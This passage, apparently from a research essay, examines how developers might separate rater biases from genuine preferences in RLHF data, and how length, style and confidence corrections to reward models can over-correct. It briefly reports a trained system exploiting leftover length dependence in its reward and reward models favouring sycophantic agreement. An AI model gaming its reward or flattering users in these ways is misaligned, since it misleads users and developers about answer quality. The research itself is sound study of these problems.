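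They tested the idea on simulated people moving around a grid in which some squares were worth visiting and others worth avoiding. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation, and half of them also made random errors. The system tried to learn both the planner and the rewards from 8,000 examples of behaviour.

Because of the theorem, Shah and colleagues relied on assumptions to separate bias from value. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough on its own, since a perverse planner could also be consistent, so they added one of two other assumptions: either that the rewards were known for most of the tasks or that people plan fairly well. To apply the assumption that people plan fairly well, they first trained the system to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust to the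 examples.

They scored each method by how much of the available reward someone would collect by planning perfectly with the rewards it had inferred. These are the averages over all the simulated people:

| Method | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% |
| Assume perfect planning apart from random errors | 80% |
| Learn the planner, with most rewards known | 90% |
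| Learn the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86% |
| Learn the planner, with neither assumption | 3% |

Learning the bias therefore worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only when the method started from a normative assumption. The last row of the table illustrates the theorem. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the grid and tested how well each method predicted a perfect planner's next moves, the method with neither assumption got 72% right, compared with 64% for the method that started from a perfect planner. Yet the more accurate method had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, so a developer who judged these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the wrong one.

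The learned planners were neural networks that planned only approximately. They recovered 86–89% of the reward from a simulated person who planned perfectly, while an exact planner recovered 98%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their results are more mixed, since the exact planner recovered only 9% from a simulated person who planned well but made random errors. Newer networks would probably reduce the loss, but they would not remove the need for an assumption. The experiments also did not test real people, whose biases may change from one task to another.

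### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Any model of human bias will be wrong in places. In *Human irrationality*'s simulations, using the wrong model of a person's irrationality did much more harm than the irrationality itself. The two theorems from Hong and Bhatia help explain which errors are dangerous. They show that a small error in the model can ruin the inference but usually does limited harm.

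In one example of a ruinous error, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Her values also lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and people nearer the top find high numbers more attractive. She picks 1, which suggests that she is at the top, but she might be at the bottom and have an unusual attraction to numbers very close to 1. If she is at the bottom, a model that leaves out this attraction is still accurate about her for almost every number, because the range is so narrow, but it infers the opposite of what she values.

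Such a case is contrived, because her peculiarity happens to cover exactly the choice that the observer saw. The more reassuring theorem excludes it with a condition on how choices depend on values. Roughly, if someone finds an action less attractive as her values move in one direction, she must not find it more attractive again as they move further. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

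where c is larger when choices depend more sharply on values. The limit applies to the squared error, so a developer who wants to halve the limit on the error itself has to cut the model's error to a quarter. The condition often seems reasonable, but Hong and Bhatia found a simple maze in which even a nearly perfect planner violates it.

They also tested the result with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a system that assumed they were skilled pilots put the pad in the wrong place. As Hong and Bhatia made the system's model of the players more accurate, the error shrank steadily, with no sign of a sudden failure.

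These results do not resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Hong and Bhatia set it aside by assuming that only one reward fits a person's behaviour once her planner is known. They also define the model's error as the difference between what she does and what the model predicts for someone with her true values, which nobody can observe. The perverse Ben, for example, hates cake and eats it. A model of a competent planner predicts that someone with his values would refuse cake, so by this definition the model is badly wrong. Yet a developer who uses the model will infer that Ben likes cake and correctly predict every slice he eats. Accurate predictions therefore do not guarantee that the model's error is small. This difficulty did not arise in Lunar Lander, because everyone knew that the players were trying to land on the pad.

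### What people assume about one another

People distinguish biases from values every day. When they watch Ben eat cake, they don't wonder whether he secretly hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, and that people often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must already share some normative assumptions. A natural reply to the theorem is that developers can rely on those same assumptions.

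This is convincing for the explanations that make the theorem surprising. A developer risks very little by assuming that raters usually choose what they value. Similar assumptions have already been useful at Google Maps, where Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Travellers make mistakes, but few people would disagree about what makes a route bad.

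The reply is weaker for the corrections that people dispute. They disagree about whether the effect of length is all value, half bias or more than all bias, not about whether raters hate the answers they choose, and everyday assumptions are too loose to settle the question. The participants in one of Evans and colleagues' experiments split almost evenly over whether a person who usually ate doughnuts preferred the café. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. They also cite evidence that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A company whose raters and users live in many countries cannot assume that they all share its idea of a mistake, so who chooses the assumptions becomes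 a question of power as well as evidence.

A developer can still check how much the conclusion depends on the disputed assumption. Suppose again that 73% of raters choose the longer answer, a gap of 1. If reasonable estimates of bias's contribution to the gap range from 0.2 to 0.6, the longer answer stays ahead on all of them, and the exact figure affects only how strongly training should favour it. If they range from 0.5 to 1.5, some put the shorter answer ahead. The comparisons then do not show which answer raters value more, and collecting more of the same kind won't change that.

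## Whether people have stable preferences that a correction could recover

A developer who corrects for the effect of length on ratings assumes that the raters have some preference between the answers apart from length. If a rater has no such preference, or forms a new one each time someone asks, the correction has nothing to recover. Survey researchers and psychologists were testing whether people's answers are stable long before RLHF existed.

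### Missing opinions and improvised ones

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions asked months apart. On several political issues the two sets of answers were only weakly related, which suggested that many were non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues, who review this research for AI developers, explain that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Non-attitudes do not predict what people do, and survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is one of the options.

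The psychologist Paul Slovic pointed out in 1995 that people may care about a question without having ranked the options beforehand. They then construct a preference as they answer, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when they hear that 10% die, although the facts are the same.

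A constructed preference still carries some information. Suppose a rater has four thoughts about a sympathetic reply, three in its favour and one against, and decides by whichever one comes to mind. If each is equally likely, she will choose the reply 75% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference like this can be reasonable. But if the wording of the form always reminds her of the objection, she will reject the reply every time, and the form will have produced what looks like a firm preference in the data.

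### Raters who defended an answer they had rejected

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if someone switched their choice. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked each to compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed the participant a single answer, said they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to explain why. In four of these ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected.

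Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. In earlier research with photographs of faces, people missed 87% of swaps. People did better with their own moral and political attitudes, noticing between a third and a half of the swaps.

In one comparison, a participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

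Wu then used AI models to sort the explanations by which answer they described, and reviewed the results by hand. Of the 182 explanations from people who did not object, 42 described the substituted answer, 71 were too vague to match to either, and 69 described the answer the participant had originally chosen. In one of these 69, the participant praised an answer for going into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, although the answer on the page did not.

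These 69 explanations are evidence against the idea that raters have no preferences. The participants had a reason for their choice and kept to it even when the page showed them something else. Among the explanations specific enough to trace, 62% matched the original choice. Some people may have trusted the heading and not reread the answer. Others may have noticed the swap but not thought it worth complaining about. Nine people who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

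Wu did not ask participants to repeat a comparison, so we also don't know whether they would have chosen differently a second time. Some of the answers may have been hard to tell apart, since Wu excluded only pairs that were about 90% identical or more. Nobody swaps answers in ordinary RLHF, so the 91% figure is not an error rate for training data.

The experiment is better evidence about how people explain their choices. In 42 cases, people justified an answer they had just rejected by pointing to its merits. A developer therefore cannot take a fluent explanation as proof that a rater had a settled preference. This also complicates the proposal to show raters their own conflicting choices and ask which they stand by, because some will defend whatever choice they are told they made. In earlier experiments with faces and political attitudes, swaps even affected people's later choices and voting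 intentions. Developers who ask raters to confirm their choices need to make sure they display those choices correctly.

To estimate how much unstable choices would matter, Wu reversed some of the labels in an existing dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of the labels at random halved the average reward gap in a small model, and reversing 33% halved it in a larger one. A rater with no preference who picks at random contradicts the correct label half the time, so these figures are equivalent to about a third and two-thirds of the comparisons coming from such raters, on top of the noise already in the data.

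When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the largest reward gaps, most of the signal remained, but reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Raters are probably also least sure of their preferences in these close comparisons.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts and genuine preferences. Measurement artefacts arise when something goes wrong in the task, such as a rater misreading the scale. Genuine preferences reflect the rater's own values or tastes.

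The researchers looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. They found pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

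These rates are less certain than they look. The average difference across all 683 PRISM pairs was 23.7 points. If 80% of them differed by less than 15 points, the rest must have differed by at least 58 on average. That seems too high, because the average was 35 in the 44 cases the researchers examined closely. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a rater who scored the two differently may have been right.

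The three remaining pairs give a better estimate because the researchers judged the two prompts in each to be equivalent. Raters' two scores for these pairs differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time, and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, one person gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

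That person may have had stable values but given unstable scores because of a mistaken belief. One request was about ignoring alarms and the other was about maximising power output, which could sound harmless to someone who knows little about reactors. If the rater consistently opposed helping anyone cause a nuclear accident but misunderstood the second request, a correction could recover that preference.

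Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers classified the first case as a non-attitude. They classified the second as a constructed preference because someone could reasonably see the reply as either balanced or evasive.

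| Type of response | Cases | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 31.0 |
| Genuine but not fully formed preference | 1 | 22.0 |

All 44 cases were selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of these inconsistent cases. The share among ratings in general could be far lower. The researchers also relied heavily on their own judgment of the content. They treated a response as a non-attitude largely when they could not think of any preference someone might have about it, and they put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category.

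A rater who scores the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 may still have stable preferences about greetings. She might always prefer "Hi there!" to a rude reply but not know what number an adequate greeting deserves. RLHF more often uses comparisons between two answers, which avoid this problem because the rater does not have to turn her preference into a number.

### Consistency as a test of genuineness

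Ghafouri and colleagues identify genuine preferences by looking for answers that stay the same over time and under different wordings, fit with the person's related attitudes, and predict her behaviour. These are sensible signs that a question is measuring something, but less reliable signs of what the person values.

A rater who always picks the longer answer will probably pass consistency checks, but she may regard the pattern as a bad habit when someone points it out. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with raters who consistently interpret "helpful" in a way the developer did not intend.

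The test can also reject real values. People who feel torn about an issue may answer differently on different days, and both answers may reflect things they care about. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for this with a category for genuine preferences that are not fully formed. Their only example is a rater who scored a chatbot's agreement with a political statement at 63 and later at 85. They called it genuine because the subject was political and the scores were moderate, although the Kanye West case also involved values and a difference only 11 points larger. With only four cases about contested values, it is hard to tell a constructed preference from a genuine but unsettled one.

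Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simplest alternative explanation, that raters weren't paying attention, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and subject of the prompts. In PluriHarms, less consistent raters also tended to give lower harm scores, which random carelessness would not readily explain.

### When people see that their choices conflict

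Economists and psychologists have tested more directly whether inconsistent choices are mistakes, by showing people that their choices conflict with a principle and letting them revise those choices. If people agree that they made a mistake, they may have a preference that a correction could recover.

Much of this research concerns the independence axiom, which says that a part shared by both options should not affect the choice between them. The usual answers to the Allais paradox violate this axiom, because the paradox's two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second.

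In 1968, MacCrimmon discussed principles of this kind with business executives for about half an hour after they made their choices. Most of the choices were consistent with the principles either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have swayed the executives, so Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave people written arguments for and against the axiom instead. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) notes that few of these people revised their choices.

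Slovic and Tversky's second experiment is harder to interpret. People read arguments for and against the axiom, then made their choices and rated how convincing the arguments were. They found the argument against the axiom more convincing, yet in the Allais problem most of them made choices consistent with the axiom.

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether people endorsed a principle before seeing that they had broken it. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates, six axioms as simple rules about coloured circles that stood for gambles. Under one rule, anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would get A rather than C. Participants decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to make the choice themselves, knowing that this decision might determine their payment. They accepted the axioms about 85% of the time. To check that people were not accepting just any rule, the researchers also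 offered the opposite of each axiom, which participants accepted about 11% of the time.

Participants then chose between gambles that often lead people to break the axioms. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who had not. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their choice of gamble on one screen, and participants could change the choice, drop the axiom, do both, or change neither. A shorter online experiment with 500 people tested only the independence axiom and its opposite.

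| Rule in conflict with the choices | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six axioms, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposites of the axioms, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The remaining participants in each row did both or changed their choices but still broke the rule. In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict were much more likely to side with the axiom than with their original choice. Online, they treated the independence axiom and its opposite almost identically.

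In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and presented the same choice in several ways. For example, a student might choose between two investments with risks at age 35 and again at age 50, and later see the same investments with the risks combined into one set of probabilities. If her choices differed, the researchers showed her both and, without showing her any rules, asked whether it made sense to choose differently. They also asked about some pairs of choices that already matched.

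Of the 596 students, 237 returned two to four weeks later and repeated the process. They revised conflicting choices to match 46% of the time, but changed only 1.9% of those that already matched. They showed 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies at the start of the first session and 8.4% at the end of the second. The students also became much less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

One principle did not gain support. It is, roughly, that people's choices should not depend on what might have happened instead, such as a safe investment they could have taken earlier. Students violated it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. Since they were willing to revise their other choices, they may reject the principle itself.

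### Discovery, invention and pressure

Benjamin and colleagues assume that when people revise their choices, they move closer to what they would want if they had thought fully and made no errors. On this view, revision helps people discover a preference. But people may instead form a new preference during the experiment, or do what they think the experimenter expects.

The students rarely changed choices that already matched, which shows that being asked to reconsider was not enough to make them change. However, the screen pointed out a disagreement only when their choices conflicted, so they may have felt pressure to remove an inconsistency but none to change choices that agreed. Only 1% of the students who revised said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, but people may not admit this or even be aware of it.

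Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules provide a better check, because participants saw conflicts with sensible and silly rules in the same format. People who had accepted both an axiom and its opposite changed their gambles to fit the axiom 40% of the time and to fit the opposite 19% of the time. Pressure, confusion or a general liking for rules could account for the 19%, but something about the axioms themselves must explain the difference. The online results don't support the same conclusion for the independence axiom, since people revised towards it and its opposite at the same rate. Those who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices than to drop the axiom, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either.

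It is harder to tell whether people who revise their choices have discovered preferences they already had or formed new ones. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had revised their choices, 46% said they had made a mistake at first, and another 38% said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers count both answers as support for the principle, arguing that thinking had helped the second group understand their preferences better. Taken literally, though, the second group's answer means that their preferences had changed, and a developer could not have recovered the new preferences from their original choices.

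If revision uncovers a preference that was already there, people should arrive at the same one each time. Among students who faced the same sums of money in both sessions, 72.5% of initial choices agreed across the two sessions, compared with 77.7% of revised choices. The increase is real but modest, and more than a fifth of the revised choices still differed after a few weeks. Students' consistency increased much more within a session than between sessions. Some had probably corrected real errors, while others had found one of several ways to make their choices consistent.

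People may leave a conflict between a rule and their choices unresolved without meaning to defend it. Nielsen and Rehbeck included a rule to take the gamble with at least as good a chance of beating any given sum. Ninety per cent of participants accepted it, more than any other rule, yet they changed their choices in only 29% of the conflicts with it. It is hard to believe that they knowingly preferred a worse gamble in the other conflicts, and many probably did not see why their choice was worse. Participants were also somewhat more likely to leave later conflicts unresolved, which suggests that some had grown tired. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that people keep some violations because they regard them as rational, in which case expected utility theory may be the wrong standard for judging those choices.

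These experiments give developers more reason to ask raters about conflicts in their choices than to correct the data without them. If Nielsen and Rehbeck had automatically changed every choice that broke an axiom the participant accepted, they would have matched the participant's own decision 47% of the time. In most other cases, they would have overruled a choice that the participant kept after seeing the conflict.

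### Judgments that are likely to be stable

The evidence for a recoverable preference is strongest where choices vary with arbitrary features of how a question is asked. Under one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's axioms, a person who chooses A over B should do so every time. When participants broke this rule after accepting it, they changed their choices 79% of the time and never simply dropped the rule. They were almost as willing to revise when a third option had changed their choice between the first two. Raters would probably also want to revise a choice that depended on which answer came first, so a developer who corrects for order is unlikely to be inventing a preference for them.

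Stable preferences are also plausible when raters share an aim and one answer clearly serves it better. For example, most people who ask for the date of a battle want the right date and will still want it next month.

There is less evidence that a correction could recover stable attitudes to risk. In the laboratory, when participants' choices between gambles conflicted with the independence axiom, they changed the choices to fit the axiom only 34% of the time. If people do not clearly endorse the axiom after an explanation and a chance to revise, a developer has little basis for assuming that their "true" preferences obey it. None of these experiments asked people to judge chatbot answers, so they offer only indirect evidence about people's preferences for warmth, tone or political balance.

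Some preferences about warmth may be more stable than they appear. A rater may want sympathy for someone who failed an interview an hour ago, and practical criticism for someone who has another interview tomorrow. If the prompt leaves out the timing, she has to guess, and may guess differently on different days. Her scores will then vary even though her view of what each person needs has not changed. The developer cannot recover that view from the scores, but can learn it by adding the missing detail and asking her again.

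## What information a correction removes

A developer can get new information by adding a missing detail and asking the rater again, but not by reworking answers the rater has already given. The data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, implies that a corrected answer computed from the original carries at most as much information about the rater's view as the original did. Anything more that a correction contributes comes from outside the answers, for example from a theory of how people err or a fact that someone looked up.

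A correction can still help, because a learning algorithm uses answers as given and may do better with corrected ones. But a correction can also lose information. A developer who subtracts 0.5 from a reward gap can add it back later, but if she deletes a comparison without keeping a copy, she loses the information it contained.

### A rater who is nearly always wrong

Suppose a rater has to say which of two answers gives the right date, and each is equally likely to be right. A perfectly reliable choice gives the developer one bit of information. If the rater is wrong with probability p, each choice gives

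information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to 0.53 bits when she is wrong 10% of the time and zero when she is wrong half the time. It is 0.53 bits again when she is wrong 90% of the time, because a developer who knows her error rate can reverse her choices. With 100 of her choices, the developer would get 10 dates right by accepting them and 90 by reversing them, and would learn nothing by discarding them. Horter and colleagues similarly reversed their AI judge's backward scores instead of discarding them.

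To correct a rater's choices, the developer has to know whether she is usually right or usually wrong, and can't learn this from those choices alone. Suppose she is equally likely to be a rater who is wrong 10% of the time or one who is wrong 90% of the time. Her first choice then gives the developer no information. But if she first answers a test question, whose answer the developer knows, and gets it wrong, there is a 90% chance that she is the unreliable kind. Reversing her next choice will then give the right answer 82% of the time, so that choice provides 0.32 bits of information. After two wrong answers to test questions, the next choice provides 0.50 bits.

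A developer cannot undo every bias this way. Suppose a rater always picks the longer answer when it is better, and also picks it 80% of the time when it is worse. If the longer answer is better half the time, she is wrong in 40% of comparisons. She is always right when she picks the shorter answer, but only 56% of the time when she picks the longer one. Each choice gives an average of 0.11 bits of information about which answer is better, and no model of her bias can raise that figure. That is still nearly four times the 0.03 bits from a rater who makes random errors in 40% of comparisons. A developer who ignored every comparison between answers of different lengths would discard her choices of the shorter answer, which are the most informative.

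### Biases that make behaviour more revealing

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan asked whether biased behaviour can reveal more about what someone wants than rational behaviour. They simulated people acting in small decision problems, with 64 possible sets of preferences, and measured how much probability an observer who knew the person's bias would give to the right set. The simulations covered eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness, random error and an exaggerated belief in one's control over events.

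After 30 moves, every bias except one allowed better guesses than perfect rationality did at one or more strengths. The exception was a model of how people feel gains and losses, in which each additional unit matters less and losses can weigh more than gains. The other biases made the guesses worse at many settings, especially extreme ones.

Irrational behaviour can reveal more about what people want, because rational people who want different things often do the same thing. In a driving simulation, each driver had one of four equally likely sets of preferences, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between two other cars. Those who planned only three steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they drove off the road to overtake. Identifying a driver's preferences takes 2 bits of information.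 The three-step planners' behaviour gave about 1 bit, and the seven-step planners' gave less than 0.01.

Random error can be informative for a similar reason. A rater who never errs will pick answer A whether it is better by 0.5 or by 5. Under the standard choice model with β = 1, raters will pick it 62% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so their inconsistency shows how strong the preference is. A developer who cleaned the data until everyone agreed would lose this information.

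Observers did badly when they assumed, as standard RLHF does, that a biased person was rational apart from random error. Their guesses about what the person wanted could be worse than if they had ignored the behaviour altogether. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer who assumes that she saw both will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

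In many cases, a model with the right kind of bias was good enough even if it got the strength wrong. Either of two models of short-sightedness could even replace the other and still do better than assuming random error. These observers knew everything about the simulated world except what the person wanted, which made their task much easier than a chatbot developer's. Still, the results suggest that discarding biased feedback is often premature. If nobody has a good model of the bias yet, the developer can leave the doubtful answers out of training and store them until someone does.

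### Length and style in chatbot rankings

Length is the main practical case because developers and evaluators routinely adjust for it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between answer length and scores from a standard reward model, and interprets this as the model following a false rule that longer is better. The correlation is large, but it doesn't show how much of the effect is bias. If longer answers tend to be more useful, an ideal reward model would also give them higher scores on average.

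Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, introduced an adjustment for style in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. The ordinary ranking gives each chatbot a strength s and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. The adjusted ranking adds four terms for style:

P(A beats B) = logistic(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

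The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The γ terms measure how strongly each feature affects the votes, and the regression estimates them together with the strengths. Length had by far the largest effect.

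After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The new order seemed more plausible because many users had been puzzled that GPT-4o-mini ranked so high, but that is weak evidence for the adjustment. Li and colleagues concede that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

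An example shows what the regression can remove. Suppose users compare two chatbots on questions about tax forms. On half the questions, the first chatbot adds the filing deadline, which makes its answer three times as long as the other's, so z is 0.5. On the rest, the two answers are the same length and equally good. Users don't care about length but value the deadline at 1, so they choose the first chatbot 73% of the time when it gives the deadline and 50% of the time otherwise.

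The ordinary ranking sees that the first chatbot wins 62% of the votes and puts it ahead by 0.47. The adjusted ranking has to satisfy two equations:

s₁ − s₂ + 0.5γ = 1
s₁ − s₂ = 0

The only solution is γ = 2 and equal strengths for the chatbots, so the regression attributes the whole value of the deadline to length.

If the first chatbot had added empty padding and users had liked it just as much, the votes would have been identical, and most people would think the adjustment had worked perfectly. The regression cannot distinguish these cases, because extra length and extra appeal always occur together in both. The developer needs comparisons that separate the two, such as showing users some answers alongside versions padded without any new facts. An even split would mean that length alone has no effect, while a 73% preference for the padded answers would mean that length explains the whole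 preference.

Li and colleagues recognise the problem and hope to run randomised trials of this kind. They note that step-by-step explanations may make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena later extended the adjustment to cover emoji and how positive an answer sounds, and again acknowledged that positive answers may really be better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another ranking that also adjusts for loading time. Adjusting for loading time seems safer if the aim is to judge the text of an answer, since the same text could load quickly or slowly, although users may reasonably care about speed.

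*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) has better evidence that an adjustment helped. AlpacaEval is an automated ranking judged by an AI model. After a regression adjustment for length, the ranking agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena's and became harder to manipulate by writing longer answers. Chatbot Arena's ranking was based on human votes and did not yet adjust for style, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge favoured longer answers more than people did. Human votes supplied outside information about the AI judge's bias, but nothing comparable is available when the bias in question is people's own preference for length.

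### Measuring over-correction

A correction that removes too much can create the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with two versions of the right answer, one of about 170 words and one of about 480. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the right answer equally often in both versions. An older reward model did much better when the right answer was long. Several newer ones, whose makers had selected their training data to remove the preference for length, did worse when it was long, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

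Fein and colleagues propose their own correction, which subtracts the direction in the reward model's internal activations that distinguishes long right answers from short ones. Because both sets are correct, this direction should contain little information about correctness. The correction narrowed the gaps, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Over-correction is therefore avoidable, at least when someone can hold the right answer fixed and vary only its length.

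They also corrected a bias towards confident answers, and varied the strength of the correction. They had each reward model choose an answer to a question and a confidence label for it (low, medium or high), then measured how closely the label corresponded to whether the answer was right:

| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | 1.5 times full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
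| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

The full correction doubled the correlation between confidence and correctness for the first model and cut it by more than half for the other two. At 1.5 times full strength, the correlation was close to zero for all three. A reward model's preference for confidence is partly a bias and partly a sign that it has detected a right answer, and the proportions differ between models. The researchers could find the best correction strength only because they knew which answers were right.

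The tendency to agree with the user was even harder to correct. Fein and colleagues could not stop reward models from favouring a user's wrong suggestion without reducing agreement with right suggestions or causing other losses. The part of the model that produced the bias also had useful functions.

### Corrections that pass the test and fail in training

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define over-correction as a fall in the true quality of a system's answers without a change in another unwanted feature. They identify two causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, which she can fix by subtracting less. Or she may have removed a feature that was partly informative, as in the filing deadline example, in which case no correction strength will generally be right.

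If another unwanted feature does change and quality fails to improve, they call the result bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training a small language model with a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty shortened its answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170, as intended, and left its accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But its accuracy on trivia questions without multiple-choice options fell from 56% to 41%, and the confidence it expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty caused neither change. One likely reason is that doubts and qualifications use tokens, so a system penalised for length learns to leave them out. Fein and colleagues had already found that reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, which would further encourage systems to omit it.

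Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can distinguish success from over-correction or substitution, even if the checker knows the true quality of every answer in the collection. The outcome depends on which answers the system writes after training, and these vary with the system the developer starts from, so a correction that looks perfect on the fixed collection may still do harm on the new answers.

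One published method for removing length bias reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole collection of prompts. But training compares answers to the same prompt. When researchers looked within prompts, all four of the more advanced reward models scored longer answers lower after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Some questions need longer answers than others, so a correction can remove the correlation across questions and still be wrong for each one.

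How much a correction removes also depends on the shape it assumes for the bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that earlier methods often assumed that reward rises in a straight line with length, and fits a curve instead. If the true effect levels off after 300 words, for example, a straight-line correction will tend to subtract too much reward from some answers and too little from others.

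*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how sensitive training can be to the amount of correction. Its reward came from an AI critic trained to predict whether answers were correct, not from human raters, and some of the score depended on length alone. Training with no correction made the system's answers 35% shorter, while training with the full correction made them 34% longer, until they reached the maximum length allowed. The paper attributes both changes to the system exploiting the dependence on length that remained in the reward.

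Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to establish that the correction had succeeded. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them in the researchers' own re-tests. Another 12 reported that quality improved after training or selection with the corrected reward, but did not measure what else had changed. To check this, the developer should train a system with the corrected reward and then measure its accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy, which is straightforward but expensive. Over-correction would still be hard to detect on questions such as how much sympathy to show, because there is no accuracy to measure.

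### Dropping inconsistent raters

Some corrections remove people instead of features. Ghafouri and colleagues examined what happens when a developer drops raters whose judgments seem unstable. They sorted the prompts in PluriHarms, the dataset of harm scores from 0 to 100, into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, they calculated an inconsistency ratio:

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of her scores chosen at random

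A ratio near 1 means that her scores for prompts on one theme are as spread out as her scores in general.

The more consistent half of the raters, those with lower ratios, scored harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average score was −0.65. Dropping inconsistent raters therefore reduces noise but also leaves a stricter group. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the average harm score by about 6.6 points.

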